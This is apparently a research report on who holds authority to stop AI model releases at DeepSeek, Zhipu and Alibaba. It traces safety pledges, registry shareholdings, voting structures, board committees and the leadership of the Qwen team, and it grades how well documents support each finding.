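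| Company | AIIA Commitments | Seoul Commitments | Team or officer reported | Reported power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Signed December 2024 | Not signed as of November 2025 | Head of AI governance | None in these records |
| Zhipu | Signed December 2024 | Signed May 2024 | Incident commander, name not public | Emergency plan includes rollback of a deployed model; who can order it is unknown |
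| Alibaba | Signed December 2024 | Not signed as of November 2025 | AI safety governance organisation; Qwen team; security team | None in these records |

### Convergence or political control?

The two main readings of the AIIA Commitments differ on what "safety" means, and this affects which releases a safety leader would try to stop.

Singer reads the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers are converging. He thinks that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired it, and that China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in its own political vocabulary. He suggests the Chinese text may lack red lines because the government did not want to seem to over-regulate an industry it hoped would help the economy.

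The China Media Project, a research group, considers this convergence largely imagined. It points to technical standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, to which 10 of the 17 original signatories contributed. Under these standards, developers test their models with at least 2,000 questions, which they update every month. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. The group concludes that the signatories probably also understood "safety" as a party-led project that puts political security first.

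It also asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and instead praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's did recommend some, along with government-sponsored ones.

The pledge doesn't settle the argument. It doesn't mention socialist values or political security, and it singles out industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as fields for testing. But it doesn't mention bioweapons or cyberattacks either, and it refers to "uncontrollable elements" only as a subject for research. The China Media Project's evidence is relevant but indirect, because it concerns what the same companies did in another setting.

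CAICT's report gives some support to this reading. It uses Alibaba's rules on personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property as its example of how a company sets red lines, but its example of limits on frontier risks is OpenAI.

Both readings could be partly right. Suppose a company's safety leader can block a chatbot launch because the model gives forbidden answers about Taiwan. She would have real authority to halt a launch, and colleagues would be used to obeying her, since a public service must pass the regulator's filing process before launch. But she might not have the authority to stop the release of a model's weights on the grounds that the model is too good at hacking. A record that someone once stopped a release should therefore include the reason.

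Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments in 2025, which started a further dispute over whether it had backed away from the pledge. A reply beneath the article calls it highly misleading. According to the reply, the supposed second round was AIIA's follow-up work plan, which companies hadn't signed because it set out future tasks, and DeepSeek had recently disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

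The available counts fit the reply better on the main point. Concordia AI describes the five companies added in July 2025 as joining the original 17, and CAICT's later total of 22 implies that none had withdrawn. It is harder to confirm the reply's other claim, that DeepSeek was among the companies that made disclosures, because CAICT's report gives the number of those companies but not their names. Either way, DeepSeek's absence from a later document is weak evidence that it had changed its mind about the first.

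### What a missing signature leaves open

The promise to appoint a safety leader is graded "stated in a document" for all three companies. It is reasonable to infer that each has appointed one, because CAICT asked for details of safety teams and a company with nobody in the post would have had trouble answering. It is not known whether that person can stop a release. Zhipu's Seoul signature also suggests that someone at the company is supposed to be able to hold back a sufficiently dangerous model, but it doesn't identify that person.

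DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed in Seoul, but each may still have someone who can stop a release. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that those that stayed away were not necessarily uninterested. A company may also avoid a foreign government's pledge for political reasons unrelated to its internal rules.

The same caution applies to surveys. Of the three developers, only Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's questions in 2026, which is how outsiders know it has an incident commander. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have similar arrangements. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, so DeepSeek may not have been free to answer.

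A missing signature can be misleading. DeepSeek had not signed in Seoul, but in December 2026 it published a policy giving a committee the power to refuse some open-weight releases. Someone who ranked the three companies by their pledges in the summer of 2026 would have put Zhipu first.

All three companies promised to disclose their safety governance measures under Commitment V of the AIIA Commitments. Researchers, journalists and customers therefore have grounds to ask each company who its responsible leader is, which legal entity employs that person, and whether they can refuse to publish a model's weights.

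## Reading ownership and votes in the company registry

China's company registry lists a company's owners, its directors and who can sign for it. It doesn't cover model releases, but it shows who can elect the directors, which can help identify who can replace the people who decide on releases. DeepSeek is a useful example because it took in outside investors twice in 2026 through a structure that keeps nearly all of them from voting.

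### From the brand to the registered company

DeepSeek is a brand, and the registry lists only legal entities. The easiest place to find the entity's name is the company's website. Chinese sites display an ICP number, which anyone can look up to find the operator, and the terms of service usually give the name as well. DeepSeek's main company is 杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司. The name combines a place (杭州, Hangzhou), a trade name (深度求索, "deep seek"), a line of business (basic research in AI technology) and a legal form (有限公司, limited company). Searching for the whole name works best, because several companies in a group may share a trade name. The DeepSeek company that signed the AIIA Commitments, for instance, is in Beijing.

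The official registry is the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System (国家企业信用信息公示系统), a government website. Commercial apps such as Qichacha (企查查) and Tianyancha (天眼查) copy its records and add ownership charts. The charts save time, but a careful reader checks anything important against the official entry.

The most prominent name in an entry is the legal representative (法定代表人), the person who can legally act for the company, for example by signing contracts. At DeepSeek this is Pei Tian (裴湉) rather than Liang Wenfeng, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*. Founders often leave this post to a colleague, and the entry doesn't show whether Pei has any say over models.

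The registry lists directors under "main personnel" (主要人员). Press accounts of DeepSeek's entry give Pei's name but not the directors' names, so a reader has to open this field to find them. The reader can then use the names to check the claim in DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* (2026) that outside investors received no board seats. If a director works for an investor, the claim is wrong or out of date.

The registry also lists the number of staff with social insurance. 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026) reports 46 for DeepSeek's main company in 2025, up from 4 in 2023, but *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄 [Huang], 2026) puts the whole workforce at about 300. Recent hiring may explain part of the gap, but DeepSeek probably employs many of its people through other companies, which may have different directors.

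The registry's change log records past versions of these entries. Exovera found that the company raised its registered capital to 10 million yuan in August 2023. DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026) reports three more increases in 2026, to 15 million yuan in April, 16.447 million in July and 19.919 million in November.

### The November 2026 change

The latest increase dates from 17 November. *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (川观新闻 [Chuanguan News], 2026) lists the five largest shareholders after that increase. Their stakes add up to 100 percent, so there are no other shareholders.

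| Shareholder | Role | After April | After July | After November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en (宁波程恩) | Holding partnership for Liang and senior colleagues | 66.00% | 60.19% | 49.70% |
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder | 34.00% | 31.01% | 25.60% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (杭州程砚) | Holding partnership for second-round investors | – | – | 17.27% |
| Hangzhou Chengli (杭州程砺) | Holding partnership for first-round investors | – | 8.52% | 7.04% |
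| National AI Industry Investment Fund | State fund | – | 0.28% | 0.39% |

Liang's direct stake fell from 34 to 25.6 percent, without his selling anything, as the company's registered capital rose from 15 million to 19.919 million yuan. Liu reports in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* that Liang held 5.1 million yuan of the registered capital after April, which gives both percentages when divided by the two totals. The table's figures of 66 and 31.01 percent come from the same kind of calculation.

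Registered capital is also a poor guide to what investors paid, because investors in a valuable company pay far more than the face value of their shares and the registry records only the face value. Chengyan subscribed 3.439 million yuan of DeepSeek's capital, but its own partners registered contributions of about 3.439 billion yuan, a thousand times as much. The press put the whole round at about 105.5 billion yuan, although DeepSeek had not commented on the amount, according to 刘 (Liu) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026).

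Liang's own investment is hard to trace for the same reason. He reportedly put about 20 billion yuan into the first round, more than any other investor, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). But Chengli and the state fund subscribed all the capital that DeepSeek added in July. His payment may belong to the April increase, when he subscribed all of the new capital, but the registry can't confirm that.

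### Who votes for a partnership

Three of DeepSeek's five shareholders are holding partnerships, which are limited partnerships that pool investors' money and hold shares in the company. Their limited partners put in money and share the profits, but Chinese partnership law does not let them run the partnership. The managing partner (执行事务合伙人) runs it and votes its shares. The partnership's registry entry lists the managing partner. If that is another company, a reader can check that company's entry in the same way, and repeat this until they reach a person.

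Tracing control of Chengyan takes two steps. Its managing partner is Hangzhou Chengce (杭州程策商务咨询有限公司), and Liang holds 99 percent of Chengce, according to IT之家 (ITHome) in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地* (2026).

Chengce remained Chengyan's managing partner after the November changes, and it votes 17.265 percent of DeepSeek with a contribution of about 5,000 yuan. The changes could easily suggest otherwise. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that 31 investors joined the partnership and Liang left its list of direct partners. Chengce's share of the contributions fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent, but it probably left its money where it was. Chengyan's partners had previously registered only 6,000 yuan in total, including 5,000 from Chengce, and 5,000 yuan is about 0.0001 percent of the new total of 3.439 billion.

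Tencent, the internet company that owns WeChat, has the largest single contribution among the new investors, 9.5653 percent of Chengyan. Its indirect share of DeepSeek from this round is the product of the two percentages:

9.5653% × 17.265% ≈ 1.65%

Tencent also holds more than 33 percent of Chengli, according to 敖瑾 (Ao Jin, 2026) in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地*. After November, that stake adds at least 2.3 percentage points to Tencent's share of DeepSeek, bringing the total to about 4 percent.

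This method can be checked against a July announcement by Korrun (开润股份), a listed luggage maker that had invested in a fund run by the investment firm Monolith. The fund held 9.7 percent of Chengli when Chengli held 8.52 percent of DeepSeek, and multiplying the two gives an indirect stake of 0.826 percent. Korrun gave the stake as 0.8265 percent, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股*.

Tencent's 4 percent carries no votes, because Tencent is a partner in Chengyan and Chengli and not a shareholder of DeepSeek. When DeepSeek's shareholders vote, Chengce votes all of Chengyan's stake, including the part whose profits go to Tencent. Tencent may still have influence as a business partner or a source of future funding, but it would have to persuade Liang, since it can't outvote him.

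金融界 reports that first-round investors gave up their votes in exchange for priority access to financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds. These rights would not give them safety test results.

The structure deterred some potential investors. 杨小小 (Yang Xiaoxiao, 2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that one state investor did not take part because its own rules barred it from investing through such a vehicle. Others asked for better terms but found that the terms were not negotiable.

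Under this structure, growing state ownership also does not necessarily give state investors more control over votes. State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money in the second round, compared with 2 percent in the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which retells a report by the technology news site The Information. Most of that money was invested through Chengyan. China Mobile, for example, holds 7.6522 percent of Chengyan through a subsidiary but has no more say than Tencent in how the partnership votes.

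### The largest shareholder

Chengce is also the managing partner of Chengli. This and his own shares give Liang control of 49.91 percent of the votes. Shareholders of a Chinese limited company ordinarily vote in proportion to their capital and need more than half the votes to pass a resolution. Liang's majority therefore depends on Ningbo Cheng'en.

冯雨晨 (Feng Yuchen, 2026) reports in *梁文锋带飞同学* that another partnership, Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao (宁波程信柔兆), owns 49.80 percent of Cheng'en. This partnership holds shares for senior people at DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund that Liang founded. Three High-Flyer veterans owned about 9.5 percent of DeepSeek through it before the November increase. 冯 (Feng) doesn't name Cheng'en's managing partner.

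Liang very probably controls Cheng'en, since most of its economic value belongs to him and every account of the financing describes him as firmly in charge. Cheng'en's registry entry is still worth checking, because if someone else controlled the partnership, its 49.70 percent and the state fund's 0.39 percent would add up to 50.09 percent, enough to outvote him.

### The missing 32,237 yuan

DeepSeek added 3,471,211 yuan of registered capital in November, and Chengyan subscribed 3,438,974 of it. Somebody else subscribed the other 32,237 yuan.

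Dividing the reported post-round valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan by the registered capital gives roughly 30,900 yuan per yuan of capital, so the missing portion of capital was worth about 1 billion yuan. 智东西 had reported in October that the National AI Industry Investment Fund was putting 1 billion yuan into this round. The fund was also already a direct shareholder, so it was the obvious candidate to hold the missing portion.

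The reported size of the round fits too. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653 percent of Chengyan, which implies that Chengyan's investors paid about 104.5 billion yuan in total. Adding the fund's 1 billion gives 105.5 billion, the total reported in the press.

On this evidence alone, the claim that the fund subscribed the 32,237 yuan is only "inferred from documents", because several other companies reportedly invested about 1 billion yuan each and one of them might have negotiated a direct stake. The shareholder list removes the doubt, because 川观新闻 (Chuanguan News) gives the fund's new subscription as exactly 32,237 yuan. The claim is then "stated in a document", and the arithmetic can be used to check the reported valuation. If the list had named a different shareholder, the inference would have been wrong despite the three matching numbers.

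### Does the state fund have a vote?

As a direct shareholder, the fund would ordinarily vote its 0.39 percent. Reports conflict on whether it has this right and whether it must keep its shares for five years, as other investors must.

| Account | The fund's vote | The five-year lock-up |
|---|---|---|
| 智东西, retelling The Information | The fund did not have to give it up | Does not apply to the fund |
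| 舒书 (Shu Shu, 2026), *DeepSeek的悖论* | The fund keeps it, but Liang has 100% of the votes | Does not apply to the fund |
| DoNews | The fund is an exception, but also a purely financial investor | Does not apply to the fund |
| 投资界 (PEdaily, 2026), *就等梁文锋敲钟了* | Not discussed | Applies to all investors |

Two of these accounts contradict themselves. If the fund votes, Liang can have at most 99.61 percent of the votes. "100 percent" may be loose wording, or the fund may have agreed not to vote. 舒书 (Shu Shu) cites The Information for the exception and warns that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms. The first three accounts may therefore agree because they rely on a single report.

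Grading the fund's ordinary vote as "inferred from documents" is reasonable because direct shareholders can vote unless the articles of association provide otherwise. It is unknown whether the fund also has a veto or the right to appoint a director. The size of its stake doesn't rule out either right, since very small state holdings in some other Chinese companies carry special rights.

Even without special rights, direct ownership gives the fund some powers that Tencent lacks. Under Chinese company law, shareholders can inspect the minutes of shareholder meetings and the resolutions of the board. They can also make decisions without a meeting, but only if they all agree in writing. Liang would therefore need the fund's signature to skip a meeting, although he could still call one and outvote the fund.

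### Liang's economic share and his votes

Press accounts put Liang's total stake, combining his direct shares with his part of Cheng'en, at 84.29 percent around the first round and 67.42 percent after the second. The 84.29 percent figure appears to be out of date, so the 17-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much the second round reduced his stake.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Propels Founder Toward Ranks of World’s Richest* (2025) already gave him 84 percent in February 2025, more than a year before the first round. At that time he held 1 percent directly, and Cheng'en held the other 99. For his total to be 84.29 percent, he must have owned 84.13 percent of Cheng'en:

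(84.29 − 1) ÷ 99 ≈ 84.13%

The same share of Cheng'en also produces the November estimate:

25.60% + 84.13% × 49.70% ≈ 67.42%

Since both published figures fit, his share of Cheng'en probably didn't change in between. That makes it possible to fill in the dates missing from the press accounts.

| Date | Direct | Through Cheng'en | Total economic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | 1.0% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
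| After April | 34.0% | 55.5% | 89.5% |
| After July | 31.0% | 50.6% | 81.6% |
| After November | 25.6% | 41.8% | 67.4% |

On these figures, the second round reduced Liang's share of DeepSeek's economic value by about 14 percentage points. If he controls Cheng'en, his share of the votes fell only from 99.7 percent to 99.6 percent, and the state fund holds the rest.

Chinese companies need two thirds of the votes to amend their articles of association or increase their capital. Liang can sell new investors a large part of DeepSeek's future profits and still make these changes alone, as long as they enter through partnerships that he manages. His economic share of 67.42 percent is barely above two thirds, so a reader who mistook it for his share of the votes could wrongly conclude that one more funding round would end this power.

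### Where the registry stops

The registry's biggest gap is that it doesn't show private agreements. A shareholders' agreement could require the state fund's consent to certain decisions, and Chengyan's partnership agreement could oblige Chengce to consult the investors before voting. Exovera notes that DeepSeek filed its articles of association in August 2023, but the public website doesn't display the text. A stock market listing could reveal some of these terms. 刘 (Liu) cites market reports that DeepSeek plans to submit a prospectus for Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026. A prospectus has to identify the company's actual controller, the person who can direct it through shares, agreements or other arrangements.

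Registry entries also lag behind events. DeepSeek completed its first round in June but didn't register the new capital until 14 July. In the second round, news of the 105.5 billion yuan came out on 30 October, but the entry didn't change until 17 November. Someone who checked DeepSeek's shareholders between those dates would have missed Chengyan. But Chengyan had existed since 21 August, so a search for other partnerships that Chengce manages could have found it months earlier.

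The registry also does not always show which people are behind an investment. 黄 (Huang) reports that some investors resold access to DeepSeek through further layers of investment vehicles, and that Liang began to vet the final investors himself. One Tianjin partnership behind the first round lists an offshore fund, SX Global Flagship Fund II L.P., among its contributors, according to 投资界 (PEdaily). The Chinese registry does not list that fund's investors. This is a bigger problem for tracing who profits from DeepSeek than for tracing who votes, because Chengce holds the votes.

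Secondhand copies of registry records introduce mistakes. 郑 (Zheng, 2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, calls Liang the managing partner of Chengce, but Chengce is a company and can't have one. Liu's English article converts Liang's 5.1 million yuan of registered capital into 746 million US dollars, which is about a thousand times too much. DoNews reprints Tianyancha's text with a notice that it does not vouch for the text's accuracy. Repetition of the same app record by several outlets doesn't confirm it, so the official entry is still the one to check.

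The registry's official website often fails to load outside China, and commercial databases have restricted foreign users. A reader who gains access should save a dated copy of each page, because the next change will replace the current shareholder list.

Even a complete company registry would not list the people who approve releases, such as DeepSeek's ethics committee, its chair or the head of the model team. The finding that Liang can replace DeepSeek's directors is "inferred from documents", and Cheng'en's managing partner has yet to be confirmed. Liang could presumably replace the managers through the directors, and perhaps the committee's members too. It is still unknown whether he can personally order a halt or overrule one.

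Formal shareholder power is also slow to use. A Chinese limited company must give shareholders 15 days' notice of a meeting, unless the articles or the shareholders set a different period. So in the Friday case, Liang could not use his votes to replace the board in time.

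## Stock exchange filings from Zhipu and Alibaba

A publicly listed company has to disclose who controls it, who sits on its board, what the board's committees do and which risks it faces. The company registry requires much less. Zhipu files these disclosures in Hong Kong under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology, and Alibaba files them in Hong Kong and New York.

False statements are riskier in these documents than on a company website because, under Hong Kong law, directors may have to compensate investors for an untrue statement in a prospectus and can go to prison for one. In one listing notice, Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, tells investors that its directors "collectively and individually accept responsibility" for the notice's accuracy. The stock exchange doesn't vouch for these documents, and Zhipu's notices open with a disclaimer saying so.

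Liability makes an explicit statement more believable, but it also encourages vague drafting. Writing that a committee "can veto any model" could create legal risk if the company later releases a model over the committee's objection, while writing that the committee "reviews" models carries little risk.

### How to search a filing

In Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), the chapter on directors and senior managers starts on page 108 and the corporate governance report on page 129. Zhipu's annual report for 2025 has chapters on the same subjects. Alibaba also files a Form 20-F, the annual report that American regulators require from foreign companies. If its English and Chinese versions differ, the English version prevails, according to Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026).

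The next step is to search the whole document for words of decision.

| English | Chinese (traditional characters) | What the word can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, authorise | 批准, 授權 | Someone's consent is necessary |
| Veto, reject | 否決, 不予批准 | A refusal is binding |
| Suspend, withdraw | 暫停, 下架 | Someone can act after launch |
| Review, assess | 審查, 審核, 複核 | Someone looks at the matter; the consequence needs another sentence |
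| Oversee, advise | 監督, 建議 | Someone receives information or gives an opinion |

Zhipu's 2025 sustainability report writes "approve" as both 批准 and 批準, so a reader who searches for only one spelling will miss some instances.

For each search hit, the reader should note who acts, what they act on, and whether they act before or after the release. Many promising passages cover customer data or product features rather than models. The reader should also record oversight and approval in separate columns, because a board that "oversees AI risk" may only read a summary twice a year, after the models in question are released.

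### Who controls Zhipu

Tsinghua University professors Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded Zhipu in 2019, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026), which names Tang and the chairman, Liu Debing, as the key controlling shareholders. Caproasia is a wealth management news site, so its claim about control needs checking against the disclosures Hong Kong requires from large shareholders.

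The financial data site etnet lists Li Juanzi, the chief executive Zhang Peng and a third shareholder, Xu Bin, as each holding exactly 123,042,373 Zhipu shares on 8 January 2026, the day trading began. These can't be separate holdings, because together they would exceed the total number of shares of that class. Hong Kong's rules can attribute one person's shares to another, for example if they have agreed to act together or control the same holding company. The identical figures therefore suggest that the three vote as a group, which is graded "inferred from documents". The prospectus chapter on controlling shareholders is the place to confirm this.

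The percentage beside the figure, 54.80, is easy to misread as a majority of the company. Zhipu has H shares, which trade in Hong Kong, and other shares that don't, and the percentage refers only to the second class. etnet's *Company Information* gives Liu Debing 91,640,723 shares, which it counts as 40.81 percent of that class and 20.82 percent of the whole company. Dividing his holding by each percentage gives the two totals:

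91,640,723 ÷ 0.4081 ≈ 224.6 million shares outside the H class

91,640,723 ÷ 0.2082 ≈ 440.2 million shares in all

The group's 123 million shares are 54.8 percent of the first total but only about 28 percent of the second.

It is less clear whether Liu's shares are part of the 123 million. If they are, the group held about 28 percent of the company in January. If they are separate and he votes with the others, together they held nearly 49 percent. Adding the two holdings without checking could therefore make a large minority stake look close to control.

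The January figures are also out of date. In July, Zhipu offered 19.8 million new H shares, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). If it sold all of them and nothing else changed, the group's 28 percent fell to about 26.8 percent.

The group's 26.8 percent could still be enough to block major changes. A special resolution needs two thirds of the votes cast, so the group can defeat one whenever fewer than about 80 percent of the shares vote. It could pass an ordinary resolution alone only if turnout fell below about 54 percent. Liang Wenfeng's position is much stronger at DeepSeek, where he very probably controls more than 99 percent of the votes.

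State-linked investors are harder to find this way. Hong Kong requires shareholders to disclose a stake only once it reaches 5 percent of a class of voting shares, so a government fund with a smaller stake may appear only in the prospectus's list of early investors. The directors' biographies in the annual report should also show whether a non-executive director works for one of these funds.

### Zhipu's board and executives

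Zhipu's first environmental, social and governance (ESG) report (智譜, 2026) describes a board of three executive, three non-executive and three independent directors, with committees for audit, pay, nominations, and "ESG and strategy". The ESG and strategy committee has three members, who study ESG risks, review the company's strategic plans and advise the board on them. Zhipu lists "technology ethics and AI safety" among the 22 topics it considers material, so the subject probably reaches the board through this committee. The committee's listed duties do not include approving models.

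Zhipu's board met 15 times in 2025, or about once every 24 days, and considered 79 proposals. Preparations for the stock market listing may have taken up many of those meetings. Zhipu released three flagship models in the second half of that year, so the board met often enough to have discussed each one beforehand, but it is unknown whether it did. In the Friday case, a board on that schedule would probably have no meeting between the test result and the upload, although it could call one.

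The board announced one model release, in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *推出GLM-5.2* (2026), a voluntary notice dated 15 June. The directors were "pleased to announce" (欣然宣佈) that the company had launched its new flagship, and the notice ends with the name of Liu Debing, as chairman, and a list of all nine directors. The model was already in service by then, so the notice doesn't show that the board approved the launch beforehand. It contains nothing about safety tests or who made the decision to launch.

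In the notice, Zhipu also told investors that it would publish the model's weights under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. So on 15 June Zhipu could still have stopped the open-weight release, but doing so had become harder because the company would have had to go back on a statement to the stock market. A safety team that wants to remain able to stop a release needs to reach the board before such a notice goes out.

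A listing could also make a halt more visible. Companies listed in Hong Kong must disclose inside information, meaning unpublished facts likely to move the share price significantly. If Zhipu cancelled a flagship model on safety grounds, it might well have to tell investors, whereas DeepSeek has no such duty because it is private. The staged release of GLM-5.3 can be checked against Zhipu's notices. Cancelling a single model is less likely to move Alibaba's share price enough to require disclosure.

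Zhang Peng is both Zhipu's chief executive and its general manager. Under Chinese company law, a general manager answers to the board and has whatever powers the articles of association or the board give him. He can probably order a model launch or delay one. The articles, which are public for a listed company, may show whether he needs the board's consent for particular decisions, though they are unlikely to mention models.

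Tang Jie is Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, but he isn't among the nine directors on the June list. The title "chief scientist" carries no powers under company law. It is unknown whether researchers would hold back a model because Tang asked them to. If they would, he has effective halt authority that a search for directors would miss.

### Zhipu's ethics committee

According to Zhipu's ESG report, the company's ethics committee carries out a "prior review" (前置審查) of the model at the stage when a service goes online. This is the report's most specific statement on model releases, and it is better evidence than a promise to take safety seriously because it specifies who reviews what, and when. It does not establish what happens if the committee objects to what it finds.

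Several other passages in the report contain words of decision. Most turn out to cover something else.

| Passage | What it applies to | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| The ethics committee conducts a "prior review" | Models, when a service goes online | Review before launch; no consequence given |
| The ethics committee conducts a "prior re-examination" (前置複核) | Research and development of models | Review during training |
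| Changes go ahead only after "authorised approval" (獲授權批準) | Product features | Approval, by an unnamed person |
| "Review first, then publish" (先審後發) | What the model generates for users | Filtering of content |
| Measures for retiring models | Models going out of service | Unknown; only the title appears |
| A security and compliance committee coordinates protection | Personal information and data | Management of data security |

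The product passage in Zhipu's filing is about quality control for product features. It describes a procedure in which a change can't go ahead without someone's approval, which is the kind of rule an outsider hopes to find for models. A new model could count as a change to the product that runs on it, but it would be a stretch to infer from this passage that anyone holds a veto over GLM.

Zhipu calls its committee the 科技倫理（審查）委員會, with "review" in brackets, which is the wording used in the 2023 *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*. Under the *Measures*, such a committee can approve an activity, demand changes or refuse approval. If Zhipu's committee applies the same procedure to models, its prior review includes the power to refuse approval. This conclusion is "inferred from documents", and the inference is fairly weak, because the *Measures* are about research activities and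 Zhipu's report doesn't connect the review to that procedure.

Zhipu's ethics rules have a bigger gap around open weights. The company lists five stages that the rules cover: starting a project, development, going online, operation and retirement. Publishing the weights isn't listed, though Zhipu may treat it as part of going online. If it doesn't, GLM-5.2 could have passed a review as a hosted service and then been released for download without a second review.

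The ethics committee also isn't one of the four board committees, so its members needn't be directors. Zhipu makes it responsible for ethics reviews, rule-making and "gatekeeping throughout" (全程把關), but the report doesn't name a chair or describe a reporting line. A committee that reports to Zhang Peng would find it harder to refuse a model he wants to launch than one that reports to the independent directors.

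Evidence about emergency powers also needs careful reading. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had an incident commander and had held a live drill. Its ESG report mentions a three-level emergency plan with regular drills, which is consistent with that account. But the exercises the report describes in detail, from November 2025, involved leaked data, altered data, a database break-in and phishing. A team could do well in all four without practising how to withdraw a dangerous model.

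Zhipu's published "red lines" are rules about customers and applications. The company refuses to let its technology be used for lethal autonomous weapons or for surveillance that violates privacy. A model that is too good at hacking would not cross these lines simply by existing, so they don't give anyone a reason to stop its release.

### The Alibaba Partnership and the board

Alibaba had ten directors on 31 March 2026, six of them independent, according to its *Standardizing Corporate Governance*. A group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership has a special role in choosing the board, whereas the shareholders of a listed company can ordinarily replace the whole board if enough of them agree.

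Under Alibaba's articles, the Partnership has the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on its nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting. If its nominees make up less than a majority, it can add directors until they do. Changing these rules takes 95 percent of the votes cast. Alibaba explains in its *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* that Hong Kong classifies these rights as a weighted voting rights structure, which gives some people more say in a company than their shares would.

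The right matters even when the Partnership isn't using all of it. If the four directors who aren't independent are all its nominees, it could add three more and hold seven of 13 seats. An outsider who counted only the current seats would conclude that the independent directors control the board. They do for now, but the Partnership could change that without first winning a shareholder vote.

Like Liang's votes at DeepSeek, this is influence over the people who decide, and it works too slowly to stop a release.

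Alibaba Group Holding, the listed company, is a Cayman Islands company. Because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, the group relies for those businesses on variable interest entities, which are Chinese companies that it controls by contract. Chinese individuals ultimately own the shares in these companies. Through loans, options to buy the shares, pledges and voting proxies, the group's own subsidiaries can direct how the owners vote, and service agreements pass the profits to the group. Alibaba owns many of its other Chinese subsidiaries outright.

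The contracts mean that the registered shareholders of a Chinese Alibaba company may have no real halt authority, so the registry alone would give the wrong answer about who holds it. The contracts also depend on enforcement by Chinese courts, which lawyers consider uncertain. But a release decision would hardly ever reach a court, because the engineer who uploads Qwen's weights takes instructions from a manager, whichever company employs her.

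### Technology ethics at Alibaba

Alibaba assigns technology ethics to a working group three levels below the board. Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future* describes a Sustainability Committee that assists and advises the board, and a Sustainability Steering Committee below it. The steering committee "plans and drives the execution of our strategic ESG goals" through three working groups, one each for technology ethics, supply chains, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

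The most specific phrase in Alibaba's description is "technology ethics", which is less specific than Zhipu's "prior review". Alibaba describes the two committees as assisting, overseeing, evaluating, advising, planning and driving. A working group under them could still have a veto that Alibaba hasn't described, but the structure looks more suited to setting goals and reporting progress. The company's other working groups deal with suppliers and workplace diversity, which rarely require a decision within a couple of days.

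Alibaba's safety work on models may happen elsewhere, in the Qwen team and Alibaba Group's security team, as the Future of Life Institute found. A document connecting those teams to the committees is missing. It would show whether a bad test result goes to the technology ethics group before a launch or only into next year's ESG report. The ethics group's members are unknown, as is whether any of them has seen an unreleased Qwen model.

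### From Eddie Wu to the Qwen team

Alibaba's annual report doesn't establish who manages Qwen now, because the company reorganised the team less than three weeks after the report's date of 20 May 2026. Press reports and conference programmes are more current than the filings on this question.

| Date in 2026 | Who was in charge of Qwen |
|---|---|
| Until 4 March | Lin Junyang |
| From March | Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, as a temporary head |
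| From 8 June | Eddie Wu, the group's chief executive, directly responsible for the new Token Foundry unit |
| From September | Dayiheng Liu (刘大一恒), head of the Qwen models within Token Foundry |

Lin's departure left the team without a permanent head for about half a year, according to 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). On 8 June, Alibaba created Token Foundry by combining its large-model unit with another laboratory. This put Wu at the centre of the group's AI strategy, Chen (2026) reports in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*.

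Liu joined Alibaba in 2021 and was already running the initial training of Qwen models when Lin left. DoNews reports that he was then also overseeing the coding team and post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour). Two employees confirmed his appointment as head of Qwen to the technology news site The Information (*Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*). On 22 September he appeared in that role at Alibaba's cloud conference, immediately after Wu's speech.

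Alibaba reorganised several times in one year, which could easily have affected a halt because warnings often get lost in reorganisations. A tester with a worrying result would probably have taken it to Zhou Jingren in April, to someone under Wu in July and to Liu in October. If the written procedure still named Lin after he left, the report might have sat unread in his inbox.

The best clue to who can halt a release at Alibaba is Wu's direct oversight of the Qwen team. He is chief executive and directly responsible for the unit, and these accounts place no other division head between him and Liu. Wu could presumably order Liu to hold a release. Liu could probably delay one himself by declaring a model unfinished. Both claims are "inferred from documents". It is unknown whether Liu could resist Wu, or whether the security team could stop either of them.

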